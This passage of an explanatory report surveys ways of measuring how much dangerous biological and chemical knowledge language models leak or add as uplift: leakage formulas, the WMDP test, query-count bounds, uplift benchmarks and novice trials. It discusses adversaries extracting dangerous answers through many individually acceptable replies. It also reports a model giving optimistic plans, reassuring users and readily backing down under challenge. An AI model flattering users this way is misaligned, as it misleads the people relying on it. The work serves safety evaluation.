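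These results support the view that information depends on the observer and that computation can create it, but they concern large datasets rather than one-word verdicts. Finzi and colleagues state that epiplexity does not depend on whether the structure it measures is relevant to any particular task, so it can't distinguish dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge such as the rules of chess.

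### What a verdict is worth to the person who asks

Decision theorists value information by how much it improves a decision. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) is a classic statement of this approach. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define the value of information as

Δ = R − R∅

where R is the best expected result a person can achieve after seeing the information and R∅ is the best they can achieve without it. The result can be money, time, good loaves or anything else the person cares about.

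An answer that would not change what someone does has no value to them, however many bits it carries. Suppose a beginner has two recipes, exactly one of which works, and only enough flour for one loaf. The beginner is 90 percent sure that the family recipe is the one that works. If a model that is right 80 percent of the time picks the other recipe, the beginner's confidence in the family recipe should fall to 69 percent, but that recipe is still the better choice. The beginner will bake it whichever recipe the model picks, so the model's answer has no value, although it carries 0.10 bits on average. For a beginner who has no idea which recipe works, the same model raises the chance of a good loaf from 50 percent to 80 percent.

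The value of the model's answer also depends on how easily the beginner could find out alone. Suppose the two recipes are equally likely to work and a flawless model identifies the right one, which is one bit. Each recipe needs its own sourdough starter, which takes two months to mature, and the beginner has one jar. Without the model, the beginner picks the wrong recipe half the time and loses two months, so the answer saves one month on average. With two jars, the beginner can grow both starters at once, and the same answer saves no time. The answer is also worth nothing if one of the recipes needs a flour that no shop sells, because the beginner would have used the other recipe anyway.

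A verdict is therefore worth most when the person is undecided and when testing the candidates is slow, expensive or risky. If the beginner could run an equally reliable test, the verdict saves at most the time, money and risk of running it. The risk may include being noticed, as with Smith's alarm. Assessors can look for tasks where selection could matter by asking how slow, expensive or risky a failed attempt would be, even if they can't estimate every probability.

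Guo and colleagues also reach the computational objection this way. They prove that a model's prediction, and any explanation computed from that prediction and the material the model used, have no value to an ideal decision-maker who already has all that material and knows how such material relates to the truth. If either helps people, it is because people don't extract everything their own material contains.

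*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies when a learning system should ask a language model for advice. It draws a related distinction between answers that change what the system believes about its options and answers that only propose an option it could already have evaluated. The second kind reveals no new fact but can save a long search. A baker who picks one of a thousand recipes for an equally skilled colleague only saves them the search, but the same pick would also give new information to a beginner who can't judge recipes.

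These values can be hard to calculate. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) proves that computing the value of perfect information is NP-complete for decisions made in several stages, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Small examples such as the starters are still easy, but an assessor may have to approximate the values for a long project with many choices, even when all the probabilities and payoffs are known.

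For studies with real people, Guo and colleagues separate the most an ideal user could gain, the part of that gain people do not already achieve alone, and the change in results when people actually receive the help. In an example using hospital records and chest X-rays, with payoffs chosen for illustration, an ideal doctor deciding on biopsies could score about 25 percent higher by using the patients' data than by treating everyone alike. That gain limits what any explanation of the data could achieve for a real doctor.

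Actual gains can fall far short of such limits. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI. About half of the studies provided explanations, which did not significantly improve the decisions. A bare verdict is easier to act on than an explanation, but a person can still ignore a correct verdict or follow a wrong one.

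## Measuring leakage of dangerous knowledge from language models

Unlike g-leakage, impermissible information leakage requires only two numbers, the strength of an adversary's belief in a dangerous correct answer before and after an exchange with a language model. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposed this measure because an adversary can learn something dangerous from replies that are each acceptable on their own. Selection outputs are an extreme case of such replies.

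### From belief to bits

If p₀ is the adversary's belief in the correct answer before the exchange and p₁ is the belief afterwards, then

leakage = p₁ log₂(p₁ ÷ p₀)

Suppose a quiz contestant has four options and no idea which is right, so p₀ is 0.25. After talking to a friend, the contestant is 90 percent sure of the correct one. The belief has grown by a factor of 3.6, and log₂ 3.6 is 1.85. Multiplying that by 0.9 gives a leakage of 1.66 bits. Glukhov and colleagues do not state the base of their logarithm. With natural logarithms the leakage here would be 1.15, so their published averages may not be in bits.

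| Belief before | Belief after | log₂(p₁ ÷ p₀) | Leakage in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.17 | 2.85 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 3.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | −3.06 | −0.09 |

The fourth and fifth rows show why the formula multiplies by p₁. Belief grows ninefold in both, so the logarithm alone would score them equally. But the first adversary ends up nearly sure of the answer, while the second still thinks it very unlikely. Multiplying by p₁ makes the first exchange's score a hundred times the second's. Glukhov and colleagues also considered comparing accuracy before and after, but accuracy ignores changes in confidence. Someone who already leans towards the right option and then becomes certain of it gives the same answer both times, so their accuracy doesn't change.

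The formula is one term of relative entropy, which adds up such a term for every possible answer. If the contestant's remaining 10 percent is spread evenly over the three wrong options, the relative entropy is 1.37 bits, less than the 1.66 for the right option alone, because the terms for the wrong options are negative. Glukhov and colleagues leave those terms out on purpose. Mutual information would count it as a leak if an adversary became certain of a harmless wrong answer, even though that would be no concern for the model's developer.

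This choice suits a developer who wants to set a limit on leakage, but it makes the measure a poor guide to uplift when a model is often wrong. Suppose the contestant's friend picks options at random, and the contestant gives every pick a 90 percent chance of being right. A quarter of the picks are right and score 1.66 bits each, while the rest are wrong and score −0.10 bits each. The average is 0.34 bits, even though the friend knows nothing and the contestant still gets only a quarter of the questions right. Without the weighting, the average would be −1.7 bits, which correctly shows that the picks leave the contestant worse informed.

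An average leakage above zero therefore doesn't by itself show that a model contained any relevant knowledge. The problem disappears if the adversary trusts the model exactly as much as its accuracy warrants, but few people or models do. In the 2025 version of their paper, Glukhov and colleagues also report how many initially wrong answers became right. Random advice would also appear useful by this measure, since it corrects about a quarter of wrong answers on four-option questions. Comparing overall accuracy before and after the advice would reveal the problem, because random advice also turns right answers into wrong ones.

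### What the WMDP questions measure

To use the formula, researchers need questions with known answers and an adversary whose beliefs they can measure. Glukhov and colleagues used questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to dangerous work. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), WMDP has 3,668 questions written by experts: 1,273 in biology, 408 in chemistry and 1,987 in computer security. The adversary was a small language model, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each of the four options before and after it queried a larger model. They found that a safeguarded model's replies could still raise the probability the small model gave to the correct option.

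The first version of the study used only 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions, all flagged by an automatic safety filter. The 2025 version used 126 questions in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in computer security, and tested more models. Both versions left out questions on which the small model was already almost certain, so the averages cover only dangerous questions on which it had room to improve.

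A small model's probabilities are convenient because researchers can read them exactly, which they can't do with a person's beliefs. But an exchange can score at most log₂(1/p₀), where p₀ is the adversary's starting probability, so the result depends heavily on what the adversary already knew. An adversary who starts at 50 percent can gain at most 1 bit, while one who starts at 1 percent can gain up to 6.6. Glukhov and colleagues warn that differences in starting probabilities make adversary models hard to compare. Converting a small model's score into uplift for a novice would be just as hard.

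WMDP is also only a proxy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still uses its chemistry questions, but notes that they cover prerequisite, adjacent or component knowledge and leave out anything too sensitive to publish. It warns that differences in scores do not directly establish differences in the ability to misuse chemistry. Glukhov and colleagues likewise note that experts did not consider WMDP's questions and answers explicitly dangerous.

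A more basic limitation is that the test supplies a list of options, unlike a real task. Someone who has never heard of Canberra can still pick it as the capital of Australia from a list of four cities, but could not name it unaided. Four equally likely options leave only 2 bits of uncertainty, so an exchange can leak at most 2 bits to someone who starts with no idea of the answer. If that person had to consider a thousand equally plausible methods, the uncertainty would be about 10 bits.

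WMDP's multiple-choice format matches selection outputs more closely, because the user already has candidates and wants to know which is best. But one of the four options is always right, which amounts to a coverage of 100 percent. The format also forces a choice. The Beam evaluation takes the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so the model can never reply that all the options are wrong. A high score therefore shows that a model can find a good candidate on a list known to contain one. Glukhov and colleagues' study can't show how much a bare choice would have leaked, because the larger model replied in ordinary text.

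Models can also get some of the questions right without seeing them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, found that three models all answered 405 of the 1,273 biology questions (32 percent) correctly when shown only the answer options. If the models guessed independently, all three would be right on about 1.6 percent. Models tend to make similar guesses, so luck could explain more than that, but the wording of the options evidently helps too. The study kept the other 868 questions as a "robust" set.

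Even on the robust set, the answer options may help a model. One model trained on filtered data scored 35 percent in multiple choice and 24 percent on a fill-in-the-blank version. An equivalent model trained on unfiltered data scored 43 and 36 percent. Filtering therefore looks more effective without the options, where the gap between the two models is 12 points rather than 8.

Newer tests rely less on picking one option out of four. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), an OpenAI study, used biology questions with more than one correct option and 70 open questions that graders marked against a list of criteria. If any combination of four options could be right, there are 15 possible answers instead of four, and the uncertainty rises from 2 bits to as much as 3.9. Open questions don't have this limit, but the leakage formula is much harder to apply to them because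 researchers can't directly read off the probability a test-taker gives the right answer.

### Newer measurements concern secrets

Glukhov and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and today's models contain far more knowledge. Researchers have since measured leakage from newer models, but mostly of secrets they had given the models rather than of dangerous knowledge.

*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) tested whether language models given a secret word would leak it when writing stories about something else. A guesser shown two stories could match a secret to the right one up to 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. If the guesser is equally accurate whichever story is right, that is about a quarter of a bit of information per pair of stories. All seven main models leaked, but in a separate comparison, models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did not. When told to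 avoid anything associated with the word, some models avoided it so thoroughly that the guesser could do nearly as well by reversing the usual choice.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that harmless replies can carry information about a secret even when a model refuses to reveal it. Its experiments included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Secrets are much easier to study because researchers choose them at random and so know exactly how uncertain an outsider is. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) uses this to estimate leakage directly. If a secret has m equally likely values,

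leakage = log₂ m − average uncertainty remaining

For example, if a secret is one of 16 equally likely words, an observer starts with 4 bits of uncertainty. If an observer who uses the replies as well as possible still has 3 bits of uncertainty on average, the replies have leaked 1 bit. This formula gives the total leakage, apart from sampling error, whereas a successful attack shows only a minimum. The demonstration used GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

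The method is hard to apply to dangerous knowledge because the facts of chemistry are fixed, so researchers can't draw new ones for each test as they do with secret words. The uncertainty is in the mind of the person asking, and it varies from person to person. Glukhov and colleagues therefore had to measure a particular adversary's beliefs, despite the problems this causes.

### Bits leaked per query

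A person can ask more than once, so a limit on the number of questions is only useful to a developer who knows how much each reply gives away. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, set out to relate the two. They treat everything the user sees in one reply as a signal about some unknown, such as a hidden text. The mutual information between the signal and the unknown, I, is the number of bits leaked per query. If the user accepts a probability of error ε, Kaneko and Baldwin state that the number of queries N must satisfy

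N ≥ log₂(1/ε) ÷ I

If each reply leaks half a bit and the user accepts an error of 1 in 1,024, the formula demands at least 20 queries.

A coin toss shows that this can't be right in general. Someone tosses a fair coin, and a friend who saw it truthfully answers whether it came up heads. The answer carries 1 bit and reveals the result with certainty, so one question is enough for any ε, but the formula gives ten at ε = 1/1,024.

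The bound also fails when replies are noisy, which matters because Kaneko and Baldwin assume elsewhere in the paper that a language model always has some chance of giving any reply. If the friend answers correctly 80 percent of the time, independently each time, then each answer carries 0.28 bits and the formula gives a minimum of 36 questions. But a majority vote over 21 answers brings the error below 1 in 1,024.

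One step of the proof is mistaken. It starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, which shows that the replies must supply at least the initial uncertainty minus an allowance for the errors the user accepts. Kaneko and Baldwin show that this allowance is smaller than log₂(1/ε), then conclude that the replies must supply at least log₂(1/ε) bits, which doesn't follow. The coin has only 1 bit of uncertainty, so no number of replies could supply ten bits. The version that Kaneko and Baldwin published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, contains the same step.

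A different bound in the same paper does survive, with a small change. If the unknown has K equally likely values and C is the channel capacity of one reply,

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) ÷ C

Kaneko and Baldwin derive the bound with I in place of C, for replies that are independent once the unknown is fixed. Using the capacity C extends the bound to adaptive questions, as long as the mistakes in different replies are independent. The change is necessary because a reply can become more informative as the search goes on. For a lock with 1,000 possible codes, trying one code gives 0.011 bits of information at first, but a full bit once only two codes remain.

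The table compares the two bounds when the yes/no answers are perfect, the accepted error is 1 in 1,024, and the questioner may ask about any group of possibilities.

| Unknown | log₂(1/ε) ÷ I | Fano bound | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 10 | None | 1 |
| Lock with 1,000 codes | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Number from one to a million | 10 | 19 | 20 |

The first formula gives the same answer each time because it ignores the number of possibilities, K. Fano's inequality guarantees that the formula holds at this error rate when K is about 2,060 or more. For a number from one to a million, the formula gives a bound that is true but far too low. If answers to questions about that number are right only 80 percent of the time, the Fano bound rises to about 68 questions, close to the 72 from the formula for noisy guessing games.

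The failure is most relevant to the simplest selection outputs, because whether a recipe works has only two possible answers, like the coin. In that case the Fano bound is zero or negative, so it offers no protection either. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?*, an article from Kaneko and Baldwin's university, MBZUAI, presents their formula as a way to predict the minimum number of queries an adversary needs. A developer who relied on that prediction might allow nine queries, believing an adversary needed ten, when one would be enough.

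In experiments on seven models, Kaneko and Baldwin found that when attackers adapted their queries to earlier replies, the number of queries they needed was roughly inversely proportional to the estimated information in each reply. This supports the idea that doubling the leakage per reply halves the number of queries needed. It can't validate the flawed bound, because both formulas predict an inverse relationship and differ in the numerator.

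### Uplift over a weak model

None of these measures takes account of other sources of help. A reply can leak 2 bits to someone who could have got the same 2 bits from a model that anyone can download. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, therefore compare a strong model that has safeguards with a weaker one that does not. They define uplift as

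Δ = success rate with the strong model − success rate of the weak model alone

A quiz contestant might get 25 percent of the questions right by guessing, 60 percent with a weak helper who answers anything, and 75 percent with a strong helper. The strong helper adds 50 percentage points of uplift over guessing but only 15 over the weak helper. If the weak helper is always available, the 15-point figure is the better measure of what the strong one adds.

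Brown and colleagues argue that most existing safety tests are too easy to show such uplift, because internet searches and unrestricted open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are enough to solve most of them. More recent scores support this for WMDP. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the open-weight models Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b both answered about 86 percent of the biology questions correctly. Even a perfect model could add only 14 percentage points to that, and the ratio U could not exceed 1.16. Their chemistry scores were 76.5 and 73.3 percent, which leaves a little more room for uplift. Safeguards hardly affected these baselines, since gpt-oss-120b refused fewer than 2 percent of the questions in either subject and the other models refused none.

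Strong models rarely refuse the WMDP questions either. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 percent of them, and they criticise Glukhov and colleagues' study for using "a poor misuse proxy". The criticism is fair for WMDP as a whole but weaker for that study, which used only questions flagged by separate safety filters. Still, a filter's flag is not strong evidence that a question is dangerous, especially when the experts who wrote the test left out the most sensitive material.

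Brown and colleagues looked for questions that can show uplift by generating 4,800 candidates and applying three conditions. Several strong models had to agree on the answer, a model with safety training had to refuse the question, and weak models had to get it wrong in at least four runs out of five. Only 50 biology questions passed, about 1 percent, along with some on computer security. Across ten models, scores on the new biology questions closely tracked general ability in biology, with a rank correlation of 0.94. For the WMDP biology questions, the correlation was only 0.11, as one would expect from a test that no longer separates strong models from weak ones. On the new questions, strong models with safeguards still gave attackers substantial uplift over the weak model.

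That result shows that uplift over a weak model is possible, but it doesn't reliably indicate how common such uplift is. The researchers chose the questions partly because weak models failed them, which lowered the baseline by design, so a random sample of dangerous questions would probably show less uplift. With only 50 questions, a success rate near one half also has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The answer key consists of the answers the strong models agreed on, so an attacker who repeats a mistake they share is counted as successful, even though the answer would fail in practice.

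The choice of weak model also matters. The main comparison used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, though Brown and colleagues report similar uplift with other leading open-weight models. They justify a weak baseline by noting that open-weight models have historically trailed the best proprietary ones by at least six months. As open-weight models improve, the same strong model will show less uplift on the same questions. Brown and colleagues expect some uplift to remain even if open-weight and proprietary models become equally capable, because a company may run its model much faster or connect it to better tools.

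Like Glukhov and colleagues, Brown and colleagues use a small model in place of a person, who is the real concern. They describe unrestricted models as cheap but imperfect substitutes for people without expertise. This substitution could make the measured uplift too small or too large. A small model may answer textbook biology questions better than a novice, which would make the uplift look too small. But a novice can search the internet, compare sources and notice when an answer makes no sense. A small model tested on its own may do none of these, which could make the uplift look too large.

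## Evidence from capability tests and trials with people

Small models are poor stand-ins for novices, so better evidence about uplift has to come from people. Some researchers give experts the same tests as a model. Others give novices a task and let only some of them use a model. A few of the tests require only selections, so their scores mostly reflect the model's judgement. The trials with novices measure uplift directly, but participants could use everything the models wrote, not just their judgements.

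### Tests that ask for selections

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, covers practical problems in virology and includes questions with images. For each question, the test-taker has to pick out all the true statements from a list without adding anything to it, so the answer is a selection output. Expert virologists averaged 0.221 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic reports a score of 0.58 for Claude Mythos 5.1 in the model's system card.

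According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026), experts taking tests of this kind had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The score of 0.221 therefore reflects one expert working quickly, and a team with a week would presumably do better.

The format also widens the gap between the two scores. Suppose a bread quiz has six statements per question and gives credit only to contestants who judge all six correctly. A contestant who is right about each statement 78 percent of the time, independently, answers about 22 percent of the questions correctly. One who is right 91 percent of the time answers about 57 percent correctly. Those results are close to the experts' and the model's scores in virology, but the contestants differ by only 13 percentage points on each statement. The better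 contestant's verdicts still provide more than twice as much information, at most 0.56 bits each compared with 0.24.

Small score differences between recent models mean little on this test. When Anthropic updated the software that runs it, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. *Section 2*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives 0.574 for that model and 0.483 for the earlier Opus 4.6. Scores have barely moved since April, either because models' judgement in this subject has stopped improving or because the test can no longer detect improvement.

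A second test measures how well the model ranks candidates. Gene therapies often use the shell of a harmless virus, called a capsid, to carry DNA into cells. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of one capsid, and the model had to estimate how likely each was to assemble properly. The score is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen working variant a higher estimate than a randomly chosen faulty one, so guessing scores 0.5.

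Using only its own reasoning and general software, with no task-specific data or tools, Mythos 5.1 outscored a simple use of ESM-2, a specialised model trained on protein sequences. It also outscored every other model Anthropic tested under those conditions. Anthropic notes that such predictions can filter candidates so that a larger share of laboratory experiments succeed. A good ranking gives the same benefit to a beginner who can make only a few attempts.

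But the score averages over the whole list, so it doesn't show how accurate the top of the ranking is, which matters most to a user. No people have taken the capsid test, so it can't show whether a specialist would have ranked the variants better.

Another of Dyno's tests does have human results, from 57 people at the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. They received measurements for some molecules, predicted the values for others, and then designed new ones. Mythos 5.1 scored above the 90th-percentile person on prediction. Anthropic found that accuracy on the top 5 percent of molecules distinguishes recent models better than accuracy on all molecules, and it now reports both.

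The people had two to three hours for this task. The models had a powerful processor, a million tokens and up to two hours of tool use, which is hard to compare with what the people had. Both of Dyno's tests used unpublished data, so the models are very unlikely to have memorised the answers.

Other developers now use similar tests. The risk evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, include a capsid prediction test and a virology test with several correct options per question.

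All these tests, like WMDP, supply the candidates. The virology statements come from people who know the subject, and every capsid variant is a small change to a capsid that already works, so a novice's own candidates could be much worse.

### Judgement on open-ended problems

A test with an answer key can only cover questions that someone has already settled. For open-ended work, Anthropic asks experts in biological and chemical defence to work through dangerous scenarios with a model and rate its uplift from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the model offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. A 3 means its help was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it was comparable to consulting a world-leading expert.

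The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2, which means it saved them meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4.

With three chemistry raters, one rating can lower the average from 3 to 2. The third expert may have been stricter, used the model differently or found a real weakness, and three ratings are too few to tell which. This matters because Anthropic calls its automated biology tests "necessary but not sufficient" and relies heavily on expert exercises to decide whether a model has crossed the CB-2 threshold, the level at which it could replace scarce experts in developing novel weapons.

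The scale is also hard to apply to selection outputs, because it grades information and guidance. An answer such as "the seventh" could score 0 because it contains nothing that a textbook lacks, or 3 because it may be the same advice a specialist would have given.

Anthropic's STEM Fellows, who took part in this kind of testing for the first time, commented directly on selection. They said Mythos 5.1 challenged poor proposals and "helped sort good options from bad". They also had to use their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers, and raters judged their finished plans only marginally feasible.

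Yet Anthropic lists poor strategic judgement among the weaknesses that keep Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. It found that the model tends to extend a user's framing instead of challenging it, and misses how errors add up over a long project. A model could have these weaknesses and still select well, because choosing among options doesn't require questioning them. For example, it may recognise the weakest of five bread recipes but not mention, unless asked, that a beginner should be making flatbread instead.

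Poor calibration is a more direct problem for selection. Reviewers found that the model gave optimistic plans and reassured users about practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and then readily revised the plan. Some of its precise figures were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward.

The same model may be a better judge of recipes for experienced bakers than for beginners, even though beginners need a judge more. A beginner who asks "Are you sure?" about every recipe gains little if the model backs down whether it was right or wrong. An experienced baker can ask about the one step that looks suspicious, and the model's reply is then much more informative.

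Most of these exercises used an earlier version of the model without its usual safety training. Anthropic suspects that this version had worse judgement than the released one, which modestly lowers Anthropic's confidence in the findings. If Anthropic is right, the released model may be better at selection than the exercises suggest.

Anthropic also commissioned a tabletop exercise with a beneficial goal, in which five teams each had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The teams combined PhD-level biologists with experts in using language models. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and the other three had biologists with more general backgrounds.

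The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage came from noticing small technical problems and steering towards alternatives. For example, they spotted a trade-off, absent from the model's responses, between two parts of a plan. Good selection involves finding hidden faults in attractive options, so in this exercise the model seems to have replaced more of the specialists' knowledge than of their judgement.

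Five teams are too few to settle the question, and no team worked without the model. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without it, but that was a guess, because nobody measured how teams would do without the model.

Later models have similar faults. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 describes only modest differences from Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic found no improvement in several of the weaknesses behind its CB-2 decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the November card for Mythos 5.2, which describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For instance, the model overestimated how original a minor variation was and was poor at telling which technical details mattered most.

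The exercises for Mythos 5.2 were larger, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

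Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but asks what score would have reached it, and doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it mattered. The first complaint is fair because, without a threshold score fixed in advance, it is hard to tell a model that clearly fell short from one that the assessors chose to pass.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help novices with hands-on biology. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, four-fifths of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus.

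The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models and 77 to use it with leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment. Nobody gave the participants protocols or showed them how to use the equipment, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know who had used a model.

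The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2 percent), as did five without (6.6 percent). The uplift ratio U is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised the ratio to about 1.2. The trial found no sign of a large benefit on this measure, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

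The group with models did better on four of the five single tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest was in cell culture, where 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without. When Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a significant difference. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because people chose whether to keep attending, so the two groups were no longer purely random.

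Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences between people. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95 percent range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86 percent probability that the true effect is positive. They planned this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

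The clearest differences were in partial progress. The group with models had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. If some of them would have finished with more time, the final success rates understate the help they received.

Participants' requests for materials come close to measuring selection. Participants with models submitted their first requests sooner, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the others. In one task in particular, the models often recommended the wrong items. The models seem to have sped up the choice without improving it, although the researchers did not set out to test this, and participants may not have shown the models the full inventory.

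During the trial, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those who had one became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. These findings are a reason to be cautious about claims by participants in tabletop exercises that they could not have managed without a model.

### Novices at a computer

The trial by Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities, had a very different result. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The trial used eight sets of tasks, all done on a computer, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

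Five of the eight sets ask the test-taker to choose from given options. Three of these, including the Virology Capabilities Test, require selecting all the correct statements from a list, and the other two have a single correct option. One set asks for short written answers, and the remaining two are long projects that involve programming.

Ten people without a scientific background did all the multiple-choice and written work over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Comparing each person's results with and without models controls for differences in ability. But ten people are a small sample for predicting how novices in general would perform, however many questions they answer. Another 47 people, with scientific training and programming experience, worked on the long projects, and most of them did a single task in one condition.

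All participants knew which condition they were in, and most of those doing written tasks received hourly pay with no bonus for good answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that this gave them little reason to cheat. It may also have given people without a model little reason to struggle with a hard question, which would make the uplift look larger. On one of the long projects, however, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. People without models therefore started with much of what they needed, which would make the uplift look smaller.

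Experts had also taken four of the test sets without models, and the novices with models outscored them on three. But the novices had ample time, while the experts had at most half an hour per question.

The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with the models' help, so many novices would have done better to submit the model's answer unchanged. Of the ratios from *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, U was well above 1, but S, which compares the assisted novice with the better of the novice and the model working alone, was often below 1.

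That finding matters for selection because, on a question with listed statements, a model working alone produces only a selection, and a novice who copied it would get the same score. Where the model alone scored higher than novices who used it, copying its answer would have helped them more than hours of conversation did. However, the novices in the trial did not know which answers to trust.

Newer models have not always helped people more. In a virology trial (see *Section 2*), people using Claude Opus 4.5 made 5.6 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those using its successor, Opus 4.6, and 4.3 for those using Claude Mythos Preview. Chance could explain the increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, or people may have had more trouble getting good answers from the newer model.

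### Why the two trials differ

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Laboratory tasks | Questions and computer projects |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours per task |
| Main measure | Completing three core tasks | Accuracy |
| Result with models ÷ result without | 0.79 | 4.16 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.24 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

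Better models can't explain the gap, because both trials used models from about mid-2025. Chance alone is also unlikely to explain it, because the two confidence intervals don't overlap, although they nearly do.

Laboratory work takes manual skill, which a chatbot can't provide. That is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain a smaller ratio by itself, because difficult handwork lowers the success rates with and without a model by the same proportion. If 20 percent of beginners can identify the right bread recipe alone and 80 percent can with a model, but only one in ten of those who have the right recipe can bake it properly, success rises from 2 percent to 8 percent, which is still a fourfold increase.

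The ratio shrinks if people without a model can catch up in other ways. Participants in the laboratory trial had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, so they could watch videos and learn by trial and error, which is a form of selection that people can do for themselves. A quiz question doesn't let people learn from failed attempts. If 60 percent of the beginners without a model eventually found the right recipe, success would be 6 percent without the model and 8 percent with it, a ratio of about 1.3.

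A model's mistakes also matter more in a laboratory than on a test, where a wrong answer affects only one question. In a project with several stages, a wrong choice of materials can spoil everything that follows, and the models in the laboratory trial often made such mistakes. Participants had to complete three tasks to count as successful, so help with one was of little use to someone stuck on another.

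Low success rates also make modest uplift very hard to detect. If a model raised completion by a factor of 1.4, from 6.6 percent to about 9.2 percent, a trial would need well over a thousand people in each group to have a good chance of showing it. The computer trial could measure its effect much more easily because accuracy on a long list of questions gives far more data per person, but that effect is further from the harm that people worry about.

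The two results are consistent if mid-2025 models greatly improved novices' answers but only slightly improved their hands-on work. Current models are considerably stronger, and neither trial shows how much of the models' improvement would carry over to laboratory work.

### People who receive only a recommendation

Participants in both trials and in Anthropic's exercises could read explanations, ask for instructions and get help with mistakes, so these studies cannot separate the value of a model's choices from the value of its other text. To do that, researchers would need another group who submitted their own candidates and saw only the model's verdicts.

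Researchers have come much closer to testing this in harmless subjects. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the analysis of AI-assisted decisions that Guo and colleagues cite, covers 106 experiments. In a typical decision task, a person sees a case and the AI's predicted answer, then makes the final choice. In experiments that provided no explanation, participants got little more from the AI than its answer.

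On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Compared with that better performer, people with AI did worse on tasks that involved deciding among options and better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but only about a tenth of the results involved creation, and the average gain on those was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

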